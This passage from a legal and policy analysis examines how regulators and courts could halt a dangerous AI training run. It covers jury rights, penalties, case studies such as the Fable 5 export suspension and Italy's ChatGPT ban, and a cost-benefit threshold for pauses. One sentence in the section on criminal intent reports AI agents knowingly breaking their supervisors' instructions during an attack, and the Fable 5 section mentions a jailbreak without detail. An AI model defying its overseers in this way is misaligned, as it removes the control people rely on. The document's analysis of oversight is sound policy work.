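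Almost any penalty that could stop a training run is meant to deter, so an AI company would have a strong claim to a jury. The government's best reply would be *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Court let an agency impose penalties for breaking workplace safety rules without a jury. Those rules resembled a building code. For instance, they allowed vertical trench walls in solid rock but required walls in loose sand to slope at 26 degrees. In *Jarkesy* the Court distinguished these rules from fraud because they did not come from the common law, but it left open whether *Atlas Roofing* was still good law.

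A rule requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of their model within ten minutes resembles the trench rule, while a duty to take reasonable care is much closer to negligence, which juries have decided for centuries. A legislature that wants an agency to impose penalties itself should therefore write narrow technical rules, although the Supreme Court might still require a jury.

### The FCC decision of 2026

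An agency can start the process without a jury. Under the system the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sends a company a notice of its suspected violation, considers the company's written reply and issues an order stating the penalty. The company can pay and appeal to a court without a jury. If it does nothing, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and a jury hears the whole case as if the FCC had never found any facts.

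The FCC had used this process to assess about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon, after news reports in 2018 that phone companies were selling access to their customers' locations. Both paid and then argued that they should have had a jury. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for eight of the nine justices, held that the orders were lawful because they didn't oblige anyone to pay. The FCC couldn't seize a company's property, charge interest or use an unpaid order against it in other proceedings.

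An agency's penalty is unlikely to stop a training run quickly. The agency could issue a penalty order within weeks, but the company could ignore it without legal consequences until the government won in court. The process can also be slow before a trial. In the FCC case, the commission sent its notices in 2020 and issued its orders in 2024.

A penalty can influence a company's decision long before it is imposed, as long as the company believes it will come. If the company discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, a $400 million penalty due in five years is worth about $250 million to it today. That delay substantially weakens the deterrent, but doubt about whether the government will sue at all could weaken it more.

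The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) notes that the Justice Department might decline a case because of limited resources or other priorities. Congress could let the agency use its own lawyers instead. It could also let companies choose between a hearing at the agency and a trial in court, on the theory that choosing the agency waives the right to a jury. A developer confident in its safeguards might accept a quick hearing, but one that wants to finish its training run would presumably choose the court.

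The Kill Switch Act doesn't clearly follow either model. The Secretary of Homeland Security would "assess" the penalty, using factors that resemble those in *Jarkesy*. The bill doesn't guarantee a jury trial before the government collects the money, or specify how the government would collect it. If the department tried to collect on its own authority, the company would have a good chance of blocking the attempt. Congress could fix this by adding a jury trial like the FCC's, but the penalty of $20 million a day would then take much longer to enforce.

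### Juries in California's courts

The Seventh Amendment doesn't bind state courts, so a state can use a different procedure. California's constitution has its own jury right, which the state's Supreme Court considered in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020). The state had sued a company that sold mortgage payment plans, seeking an injunction, refunds and penalties under the Unfair Competition Law and the false advertising law.

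The court held that a judge could decide the whole case, including the penalties. It reasoned that both statutes are mainly meant to prevent harm through orders that judges have traditionally made, and that judges are well placed to apply the statutes' broad standards, such as "unfair", consistently. California's attorney general could therefore bring an unfair-competition case against an AI developer without needing a jury.

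The ruling may not extend to SB 53. That law lets the attorney general seek a penalty but does not specifically authorize an injunction, so a case under it looks more like an ordinary claim for money. SB 1047 provided for injunctions, but it also used the standard of reasonable care, so a company could have argued for a jury. By leaving injunctions out of SB 53, California may also have made the penalty slower to enforce.

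### When a civil penalty becomes criminal punishment

A penalty can be punitive enough to require a jury but still count as civil, so the lower standard of proof applies. If a court decides the penalty is really criminal, the state must meet the higher standard, and the constitutional ban on trying someone twice for the same crime also applies.

Courts first ask whether the legislature meant the penalty to be civil. If it did, they ask whether the penalty is nevertheless so punitive that the label is wrong. They use a list of factors from *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that took citizenship away from people who left the country to avoid the draft:

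- whether the sanction restrains or disables the person
- whether history has treated it as punishment
- whether it requires a guilty state of mind
- whether it promotes retribution and deterrence
- whether the conduct is already a crime
- whether the sanction has some other legitimate purpose
- whether it is excessive for that purpose

Regulators fined three bankers and barred them from the industry over improper loans, and prosecutors later charged them with crimes involving the same loans. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the bankers argued that the government had already punished them, but the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution. It held that only the "clearest proof" can turn a penalty Congress called civil into a criminal one. A deterrent purpose alone doesn't make a penalty criminal, because many civil penalties are meant to deter.

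A daily penalty for training without safeguards would almost certainly count as civil. It takes money, not liberty, it doesn't require a guilty mind, and its obvious purpose is to protect the public. The risk that it would count as criminal would increase if the legislature made the same conduct a crime, required proof of wilfulness and set an amount far above what was needed to secure compliance.

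### The limit on excessive fines

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and in 2019 the Supreme Court confirmed that this limit binds the states. It can apply to civil penalties that are partly punishment, though the Court hasn't decided whether it protects corporations. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government tried to confiscate $357,144 in cash that a man had failed to declare when leaving the country. The Court found the confiscation grossly disproportionate because the money was lawful and his offence had caused little harm.

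California's Supreme Court considers the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar statutes and the defendant's ability to pay. The invented company could easily pay $300 million. It would argue that nobody had been hurt, and that $300 million is 300 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The state would have to persuade the court to weigh the disaster that the safeguard was meant to prevent. That argument is stronger when a company has failed to protect against theft than when it has left a paragraph out of a published framework.

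Large daily penalties can also deter a company from challenging a rule in court if they keep growing during the case. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court struck down penalties so severe that railway companies could hardly risk testing the law. At $20 million a day, a company that continued for 70 days and lost would owe $1.4 billion. A judge would be more likely to accept that total if the company could get a prompt ruling, or if the law reduced the penalty for an honest and reasonable challenge.

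### How much extra procedure is worth accepting

Larger penalties deter better only if the extra procedure doesn't reduce the chance of collecting them too much. If an agency has an 80 percent chance of collecting $100 million, the expected penalty is $80 million. If the legislature raises the amount to $400 million but the company fights harder and demands a jury, the chance might fall to 50 percent. The expected penalty would still rise to $200 million, just enough to match the company's gain from not pausing. The larger penalty would deter less than the old one only if the chance of collecting it fell below 20 percent.

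Keeping the penalty small doesn't reliably avoid a jury either. The fine in *SEC v. Jarkesy* was $300,000, and the Seventh Amendment applies to disputes over more than $20. If Congress has to provide a jury, it may as well set a penalty large enough to matter. It would gain much less by making the penalty criminal, because the higher standard of proof would help a company whenever the evidence about its safeguards was mixed.

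## What happened when authorities tried to stop AI training or services

There is no public record of an authority halting a large training run because the finished model might be dangerous. But regulators and private plaintiffs have tried to stop AI companies from using certain data, offering a service or giving people access to a model. They mostly relied on privacy, copyright and export law, because those laws already existed. In the cases below, the halts took between a few hours and a few weeks, and courts refused all three contested injunction requests they ruled on.

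### The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

The fastest halt followed a government order in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, phoned administration officials to report a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on the morning of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called again at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but did not explain the threat.

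Anthropic kept the models running through several hours of persuasion and a deadline, until it got a formal order. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 pm. The letter had legal force, and a wilful violation of American export controls is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

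The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, though the letter had not ordered it to switch anything off.

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the evidence behind it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published by Anthropic, describes tests in which several weaker models found the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. These are the company's own tests of its product, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report. A person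 familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

A hearing would have been useful because an independent expert could have tested the point in dispute in a day or two. The letter gave no details of the danger, so Anthropic could not properly answer it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

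On 26 June the department let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for security risks and deal with them. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

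By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also refuses more harmless requests. The government could probably have got the same filter by giving Anthropic a deadline first, as mine inspectors do with ordinary violations. If the invented company's chips sat idle for 18 days, it would lose $180 million.

### Whether the Commerce Department had the power

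The letter cited two legal grounds, and both are doubtful. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of its product reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for this concern, but calls it unprecedented to use that rule against every foreign person in the world.

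It is also unclear whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's export bureau treated remote access to cloud software as outside its rules. A bill pending in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the bureau doesn't have that power yet.

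Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether letting a foreigner use the model counts as an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the weights or the source code. The government's best reply is that a rival could use distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The essay doubts that this is enough, because the same rules don't treat giving a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

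No judge ruled on the order in time to affect the suspension. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June, 11 days after the letter, to cancel the order and forbid its enforcement. The government lifted the controls a week later, so even a very quick ruling could have shortened the suspension by only a few days.

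The same kind of letter would have a stronger legal basis against a training run but might achieve less. Engineers who work on a model's weights handle the technology itself, and giving a foreign employee access to the weights probably counts as a release, according to the Harvard essay. The Commerce Department could therefore make a decent case for keeping the hypothetical company's foreign engineers away from the half-trained model. This might slow the work badly, since AI companies employ many foreigners, but the company could keep the chips running and finish the training with American staff.

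### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy stopped a service almost as quickly in 2023. Its data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' personal data. Ten days later, the Garante issued an urgent order temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, according to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026). The Garante did not need to go to court first. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

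On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban and listed what it wanted OpenAI to do. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after four weeks offline there. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI had promised to make its privacy policy easier to find and to give Europeans a form for keeping their data out of training. OpenAI also introduced age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The order was effective at changing the product, but it did not stop OpenAI from training models in the United States.

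The fine took far longer than the ban, and a court later annulled it. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November. It had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to Reuters' *Italy fines OpenAI over ChatGPT privacy rules breach* (2024). In March 2025 the Rome court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. It annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, almost three years after the original ban.

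OpenAI won because it had opened a subsidiary in Ireland. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its main base. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Italian proceedings began. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. The Rome court disagreed and held that the Garante should have sent the unfinished case to Ireland. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out that the court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules (PPC Land, 2026).

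A law on dangerous training should avoid this problem, and could easily do so by specifying that the authority that opens a case keeps it, even if the company later reorganises or moves. Otherwise a company with 70 days of training left could use up much of that time arguing about which regulator is in charge.

The Cross-Border Data Forum article found that no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. It also noted that a Luxembourg court had just annulled a €746 million privacy fine against Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules, but found that the regulator hadn't properly assessed fault and proportionality. The article argues fairly persuasively that European regulators changed AI products more through urgent orders and negotiation than through fines.

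Italy had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot downloaded millions of times within days. In January 2025 the Garante ordered the two Chinese companies behind it to stop processing Italian users' data (Garante Privacy, 2026). The companies had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still reach the website. The ban was still in place in 2026, but it did not affect DeepSeek's ability to train new models in China.

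### Brazil's order to Meta

In 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, issued an order that applied to AI training itself. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had announced on 22 May that it might train AI models on Brazilians' public posts (The Brazilian Report, 2024). Its new privacy policy took effect on 26 June, and the ANPD suspended the policy six days later.

The regulator acted because of an "imminent risk" of serious damage that would be irreparable or hard to repair, according to The Star's *Brazil requires Meta to stop taking user data to train AI* (2024). It did not claim that anyone had yet suffered such damage. Part of the concern was photographs of children, which Human Rights Watch (2024) had warned could end up in training data. Nobody has a reliable way to remove what a model has learned from someone's photographs. The same reasoning could support an order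 to halt a dangerous training run before it finishes, although the danger would be harder to establish.

Meta had five working days to show that it had complied, or it would owe 50,000 reais (about $8,800) a day. A year of disobedience would have cost about $3.2 million, which is trivial for Meta. In the invented case, the daily fine would pay for a little over a minute of computing.

Meta called the decision a setback and asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the regulator upheld the order but gave Meta more time to prove it had complied, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. A week later Meta switched off some of its AI features in Brazil. The ANPD let it resume training on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to refuse.

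Meta had good reason to give in apart from the penalty, whose size can't explain the decision. It had well over 100 million users in Brazil and would have to deal with the regulator for years, and the restriction affected only a small part of its training data.

The order may also have discouraged other companies from disclosing their plans. Ronaldo Lemos, of a technology think tank in Rio de Janeiro, told the Associated Press (2024) that Meta was punished for being the only large company to announce its plans clearly in advance. He expected others to disclose less. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act could have the same effect. One answer is to require every developer to report its training plans confidentially, so that a company gains nothing by keeping quiet.

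### Requests to judges in Ireland, Germany and California

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. In August 2024 it went to the High Court over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. X had been using Europeans' public posts to train Grok since 7 May. The commission used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, which it can do when it considers there is an urgent need to protect people's rights, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X halts data processing for AI model* (2024). It was the first lead regulator in the EU to take such a step.

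X agreed to suspend the processing on 8 August, the same day as the commission's court proceedings, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). X gave the court an undertaking, a formal promise that a judge can enforce through contempt, not to use the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September X made the promise permanent and the commission dropped the case, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024).

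The judge therefore never had to decide whether X had broken the law, and X could keep training Grok on other data. Grok's developer, xAI, released Grok-2 five days after the first undertaking. The commission went to court 93 days after X began using the posts. By day 93, the invented company would have only a week of training left.

The same regulator had already persuaded Meta to pause a similar plan without going to court. In June 2024 Meta agreed not to train on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted nearly a year, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The commission used the time to get an opinion from the EU's privacy regulators on how the law applied to AI models. Meta added clearer notices, better ways to object and measures to remove identifying details. A court order lasting 11 months would be very hard to get, but a company may agree to a pause that long if it expects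 to be allowed to go ahead afterwards.

When Meta announced that it would start training its AI models on 27 May 2025, a German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an emergency injunction. The court held a hearing on 22 May and refused the request the next day. It thought Meta was probably acting lawfully, based on a quick review of the evidence. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training them, that it had no equally effective but less intrusive way to do so, and that users could object.

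The consumer group lost, but the court ruled four days before the training was due to start, which suggests that a government could get a ruling in time to stop a training run. This was possible only because Meta had announced the date in advance. A law could require developers to give notice of large runs so that courts have time to rule before they start. Plaintiffs would still have to act quickly. That August, a court in Schleswig rejected a similar request from a Dutch foundation because the foundation had waited too long for the matter to count as urgent.

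American courts have moved more slowly. In October 2023 several music publishers sued Anthropic for training its models on song lyrics (*Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*), and that November they asked for a preliminary injunction. A judge in Tennessee moved the case to California in June 2024, and the publishers had to file their request again. In January 2025 the two sides settled part of the request when Anthropic agreed to maintain safeguards that stop its models from reproducing lyrics.

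The publishers also asked the court to stop Anthropic from using their lyrics to train future models. Judge Eumi Lee refused on 25 March 2025. She found that the publishers had not shown irreparable harm, because money could make up for lost licence fees, and that they had not clearly defined which songs the order would cover. Sixteen months had passed since the first request, long enough for almost five runs like the hypothetical one. A state trying to stop one identifiable run could more easily argue that money wouldn't be enough, and the run would be much easier to define than a growing list of songs.

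### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made several companies delete models. It accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and any models it had developed with them. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial recognition models and stop using the technology for security for five years.

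These orders came well after the training. Everalbum had begun building its face datasets in 2017, more than three years before the settlement. The companies agreed to the terms, so no court had to decide in a contested case whether the FTC could demand deletion. None of the models had cost close to $1 billion.

The FTC's reasoning would also be hard to apply to the invented company. The FTC argues that a company shouldn't keep something it made from data it had no right to use. If the company's data was lawful and only a safeguard was missing, a judge would probably prefer to order it to install the safeguard rather than delete the model. Courts and plaintiffs are cautious about deletion even when the data was not lawful. When Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, it promised to destroy the pirated files but not the models.

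### How long each attempt took

The table measures time from the first formal step, either an agency's order or a request to a court. It leaves out the FTC settlements and Meta's European pause because no order or lawsuit marks when those efforts began.

| Attempt | First formal step | What stopped | Time to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department and Anthropic | Licence letter, 12 June 2026 | All use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | About 5 hours |
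| Irish regulator and X | Court application, 8 August 2024 | Use of some European posts to train Grok | Same day, by agreement |
| Italian regulator and OpenAI | Urgent order, 30 March 2023 | ChatGPT in Italy | 1 day |
| Brazilian regulator and Meta | Preventive order, 2 July 2024 | Use of Brazilian posts for training | 5 working days allowed, later extended |
| Italian regulator and DeepSeek | Urgent order, January 2025 | Part of the service in Italy | No full halt |
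| German consumer group and Meta | Injunction request, May 2025 | Nothing | Refused within weeks |
| Dutch foundation and Meta | Injunction request, 2025 | Nothing | Refused as not urgent |
| Music publishers and Anthropic | Injunction request, November 2023 | Nothing | Refused after 16 months |

Every halt in the table came from an agency's order or a company's agreement. Courts ruled on three contested requests, all from private plaintiffs, and refused all of them. Eight cases are too few to prove much, and those plaintiffs may have had weaker claims, but the pattern supports letting an agency act before a judge does.

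The fast results are probably a poor guide to how long it would take to halt a training run. Most of the cases were about privacy or copyright, and the authority could show what the company was doing from its published policies or its product. On day 30 of the invented run, the authorities would have only one employee's documents, and nobody outside the company would have seen the model. The Fable order is the only one in the table based on the danger of a model's capabilities, and the two sides still disagreed about that danger after the government withdrew the order.

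Most of these companies also lost fairly little by complying. X and Meta lost one source of training data but could use others, and OpenAI lost its users in one country for four weeks. Anthropic lost much more, but it kept its models and could expect to sell them again once it had satisfied the government. An order to halt a training run might prevent the invented company from ever having the model.

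Most of the companies also wanted to keep their customers in the country that gave the order. A developer with nothing on sale yet has no customers to lose, and it may expect a finished model to be valuable enough to justify a long legal fight. DeepSeek is the closest example of a company that rejected the regulator's authority, and Italy only made its chatbot harder to get. In all the other halts, the company's own staff switched off the service or stopped using the data, so no authority has yet had to shut down a developer's machines.

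## Proof, speed and fairness compared with attempt and conspiracy charges

None of the halts described so far began with an arrest. If the law made it a crime to build a forbidden system, prosecutors could also act on day 30 of the hypothetical run, and they have powers that civil agencies lack. But they would have to prove what particular people meant to build, and the company could finish its model long before the trial.

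### What prosecutors would have to prove

Suppose Congress has made it a crime to build a superintelligent system. The law might not cover a half-finished one, because federal law has no general crime of attempt. Congress has instead outlawed attempts at particular crimes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* (2025). The Sanders–Casar bill mentions attempts, so assume this law does too.

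Prosecutors would then have to prove the two elements of an attempt, intent and a substantial step. The Ninth Circuit's *Attempt*, which guides judges on instructing juries, describes the first as specific intent to commit the underlying crime, so prosecutors would have to show that someone at the company wanted this run to produce a superintelligence. The employee's documents are poor evidence of that, because an executive who skipped a security test to save a week may just have been careless.

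Prosecutors would look for a board paper that set superintelligence as the goal, or an internal forecast that this model would outperform people at most things. They could also quote the company's public statements, since several AI companies say they hope to build superintelligence. The defence would answer that an ambition for the next decade doesn't show what anyone expected from one 100-day run.

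Human intent is especially hard to prove when software does something its developer never wanted. Axios reported that in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages acknowledging that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Those messages might be excellent evidence for a stop order based on loss of control, but they would do little to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack, and might suggest the opposite.

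A substantial step has to strongly corroborate the criminal intent. The step looks easier to prove because the company has spent $300 million and finished 30 percent of the work, but the same chips and data could produce a lawful model. Prosecutors would want something that a lawful project wouldn't include, such as a second set of test results that the company hid from inspectors.

Courts also disagree about how close to the crime a defendant must be. In a 2023 case, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit noted that in three of four earlier attempts, the crime was a day or less away. The invented company is 70 days from a finished model. But the Congressional Research Service concludes that the greater the harm, the earlier courts will find a substantial step, which would help prosecutors in a superintelligence case.

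The company could not escape by showing that its run was too small to produce a superintelligence, because factual impossibility is generally no defence. Abandoning the effort after taking a substantial step is generally not a defence in federal court either. This weakens the incentive to stop, because an executive who halts the run on day 31 has already committed the crime, although halting may lead to a lighter sentence.

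A conspiracy charge could apply earlier than an attempt charge. A separate federal statute covers conspiracies to commit any federal crime, and board approval followed by an order for the chips may be enough to violate it before training begins. Prosecutors would still have to prove that at least two people agreed to build a superintelligence, so they would face most of the same problem of proof.

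Congress could avoid much of this by making an earlier step a crime in itself, as the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill does. It is already illegal to make plates for counterfeiting money, even if no one prints a note. A similar law could ban knowingly training a model using more than 10^26 operations without a licence. Prosecutors would then only have to show that an executive knew the size of the run and had no licence.

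### When the chips would stop

Police need only probable cause to arrest someone, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. The Supreme Court has refused to define this as a percentage, but it is a lower standard than the "more likely than not" of a civil trial. A grand jury uses the same standard when it decides whether to indict, or formally charge, someone. Only a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

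The state could therefore arrest the chief executive with weaker evidence than it would need to win a civil penalty. But the arrest wouldn't stop the run, which would finish on day 100. If prosecutors spent a week checking the documents and made an arrest on day 37, the Speedy Trial Act would generally give them until day 67 to obtain an indictment and until day 137 to start the trial. Judges often allow much longer in complicated cases.

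A judge could bar the arrested executive from working on the model as a condition of pretrial release. The company's engineers could keep working on it unless they were also defendants.

A search warrant is much more likely to stop the run in time. A judge can issue one on probable cause, without hearing from the company, and it can allow agents to seize property used to commit a crime. Agents could disconnect the chips on day 37, but they would probably copy the files and leave, since the chips might fill several buildings and belong to a cloud provider with other customers. A seizure would also need probable cause that a crime was under way, including the required intent, and documents about missing safeguards might not provide it.

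The company might also stop voluntarily when agents arrived. Its lawyers would advise executives to consider stopping, since anyone who continued after the search would find it harder to claim an innocent mistake.

### The tools side by side

The times in this table are estimates for the invented case, assuming that a suitable statute exists and, for the injunction, that the judge treats the case as urgent.

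| | Attempt or conspiracy charge | Licence enforcement | Stop order | Injunction | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the burden | Prosecutors | The company when it applies; the agency when it revokes | The agency | The state | The state |
| Standard of proof | Probable cause to arrest; beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Usually more likely than not | Set by the statute, and often low at first | Likely to win for a temporary order; more likely than not for a permanent one | More likely than not |
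| State of mind | Intent to build the forbidden system | Usually none | Usually none | Usually none | Often none, though it can affect the amount |
| When the run stops | About day 37 if agents seize the machines; otherwise probably not in time | Before day 1 if the company waits for approval; otherwise it takes an order | Day 31 to 37 | Day 34 to 62 | Only if the company chooses to stop |
| Hearing | Before conviction, but not before arrest | Normally before revocation | Afterwards in an emergency | Normally before the order | Before the company has to pay |
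| Main sanction | Prison or a criminal fine | Loss of permission | The halt, with penalties for disobedience | The halt, with contempt for disobedience | Money |
| Cost of an error | A person's liberty and reputation | Delay, and idle chips if the company has no other use for them | About $10 million a day in idle chips | About $10 million a day in idle chips | Money, which the state can refund |

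The criminal column has both the lowest and the highest standards of proof in the table, which makes it easy to start a criminal investigation but hard to settle one quickly. The civil options look faster mainly because the state doesn't have to prove intent. A judge can find out within days whether a shutdown switch exists, but might need months to decide what a board of directors intended.

### Why a reversible pause can require less proof

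The standard of proof determines which side bears more of a court's mistakes. The usual civil standard makes sense if wrongly ruling for one side is about as bad as wrongly ruling for the other. For criminal cases, however, the eighteenth-century English judge William Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should be at least 10/11, or 91 percent, sure of guilt before convicting.

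The same reasoning applies to a pause. Let p be the probability that the run will cause a disaster if nobody stops it. A justified pause avoids a loss of H, and a wrongful pause costs C. Pausing is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

Posner's formula for injunctions has the same form, but his P is the state's chance of winning in court. Here p is the chance of the disaster, which may be far smaller. For example, the state could be certain to prove that a safeguard was missing even if most runs without it would end harmlessly.

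If a 14-day pause costs $140 million in idle chips and could prevent a loss of $500 million, the damage threshold for a critical harm in SB 1047, the pause is worthwhile when the probability of that loss exceeds 140/640, or about 22 percent. That is less than half the probability required by a "more likely than not" standard.

The answer depends heavily on how long the pause lasts and how large the disaster is. The table uses the costs of the invented run and adds a disaster costing $100 billion.

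| Action | Cost if wrongful | Probability needed, $500 million loss | Probability needed, $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day pause | $140 million | 22% | 0.14% |
| 45-day pause | $450 million | 47% | 0.45% |
| 90-day pause | $900 million | 64% | 0.89% |
| Deleting the model on day 30, with a 14-day halt | $440 million | 47% | 0.44% |
| Deleting the finished model | $1 billion | 67% | 0.99% |

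If the loss were $500 million, a 50-day pause would require a probability of exactly 50 percent. A longer pause would require more proof than an ordinary civil case. Deleting the finished model would require even more, even counting only the $1 billion cost of computing. If the company expected the model to earn $3 billion, the required probability would rise to 86 percent.

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the employee's documents are accurate, and that training without the safeguards carries a 1 percent risk of disaster. The overall risk is then 0.7 percent, which is far too low to justify even a 14-day pause if the disaster would cost $500 million. If it would cost $100 billion, the same risk justifies a pause of 14 or 45 days but not 90. So the argument for a low standard depends on believing that the disaster could be enormous, and critics who doubt this can accept the formula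 and still reject the pause.

The formula also compares a measure only with doing nothing. At $100 billion, deleting the model on day 30 satisfies the formula, but encrypting the saved files might avoid the same loss at much lower cost. An agency should compare the available measures with one another before choosing.

It also counts the cost of idle chips only when the pause turns out to be unnecessary, although that cost is the same when the danger is real. If H doesn't already include that cost, the test for a 14-day pause becomes p > C/H, which raises the threshold from 22 to 28 percent.

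Repeated short pauses could let an agency avoid the higher threshold for a long one. If a 14-day pause is justified at 22 percent, the agency could keep renewing it on the same evidence. Five such pauses would last 70 days and cost $700 million, but a single 70-day pause would have required 58 percent. A renewal should therefore require better evidence than the original order.

Some of the missing harms are harder to put in dollars. The company might lose its lead, a rival might train the same model anyway, and an official who can halt a run on weak evidence might use the power against a political opponent. On the other side, the $500 million figure doesn't count deaths. A wrongful pause hurts the company, while a missed danger hurts the public. Compensation would make the state bear some of the cost of its mistakes. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, included payments to innocent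 parties in the emergency powers of a model law it published in 2024.

Nobody could calculate p accurately on day 30, so a judge shouldn't claim to. The formula is more useful to a legislature, which can set a low standard of proof for a short order and a higher one for extending it.

### Shavell on when the law should act

*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classified methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, when enforcement happens and who carries it out. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) followed the same outline and gave more examples. The state can prevent an act, as when it fences off a reservoir or refuses to let a nuclear plant operate. It can punish the act whether or not harm follows, as when it fines a hotel for having no sprinklers. Or it can act only after harm occurs, as when it makes the hotel pay for fire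 damage.

Shavell's argument for waiting until harm occurs is that the state often knows less than the people it regulates, and harm is evidence that an act was dangerous. Waiting also leaves far fewer cases, because most careless acts hurt nobody. He guessed that a legal system would have at least a thousand times as many cases if it tried to deal with every act that might lead to an accident.

The argument for acting earlier is that the threat of a later penalty may not deter people, because they may escape detection or have too little money to pay for the harm (Shavell's judgment-proof problem). A fine for the act itself can be much smaller than the harm, so it can deter people who have less money. In one of Shavell's examples, it deters someone with only a tenth of the assets that a penalty based on harm would require.

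The developer of an AI model knows far more about it than any regulator does, which favours waiting until harm occurs before acting. But a payment after a catastrophe wouldn't bring anyone back to life, even if the company could afford it. Cost also favours early action, because very few companies can afford a $1 billion training run. Inspecting each one would be much cheaper than putting a police officer in every car, to use Shavell's example.

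His account of fire safety suggests how the state can regulate despite its ignorance. Regulators usually require sprinklers and marked exits, which they can judge sensibly and check easily. They mostly don't regulate details such as how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. An AI regulator could similarly require a tested shutdown switch and protected weights before training, and leave the choice of training data to the developer. The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows whether those safeguards matter most.

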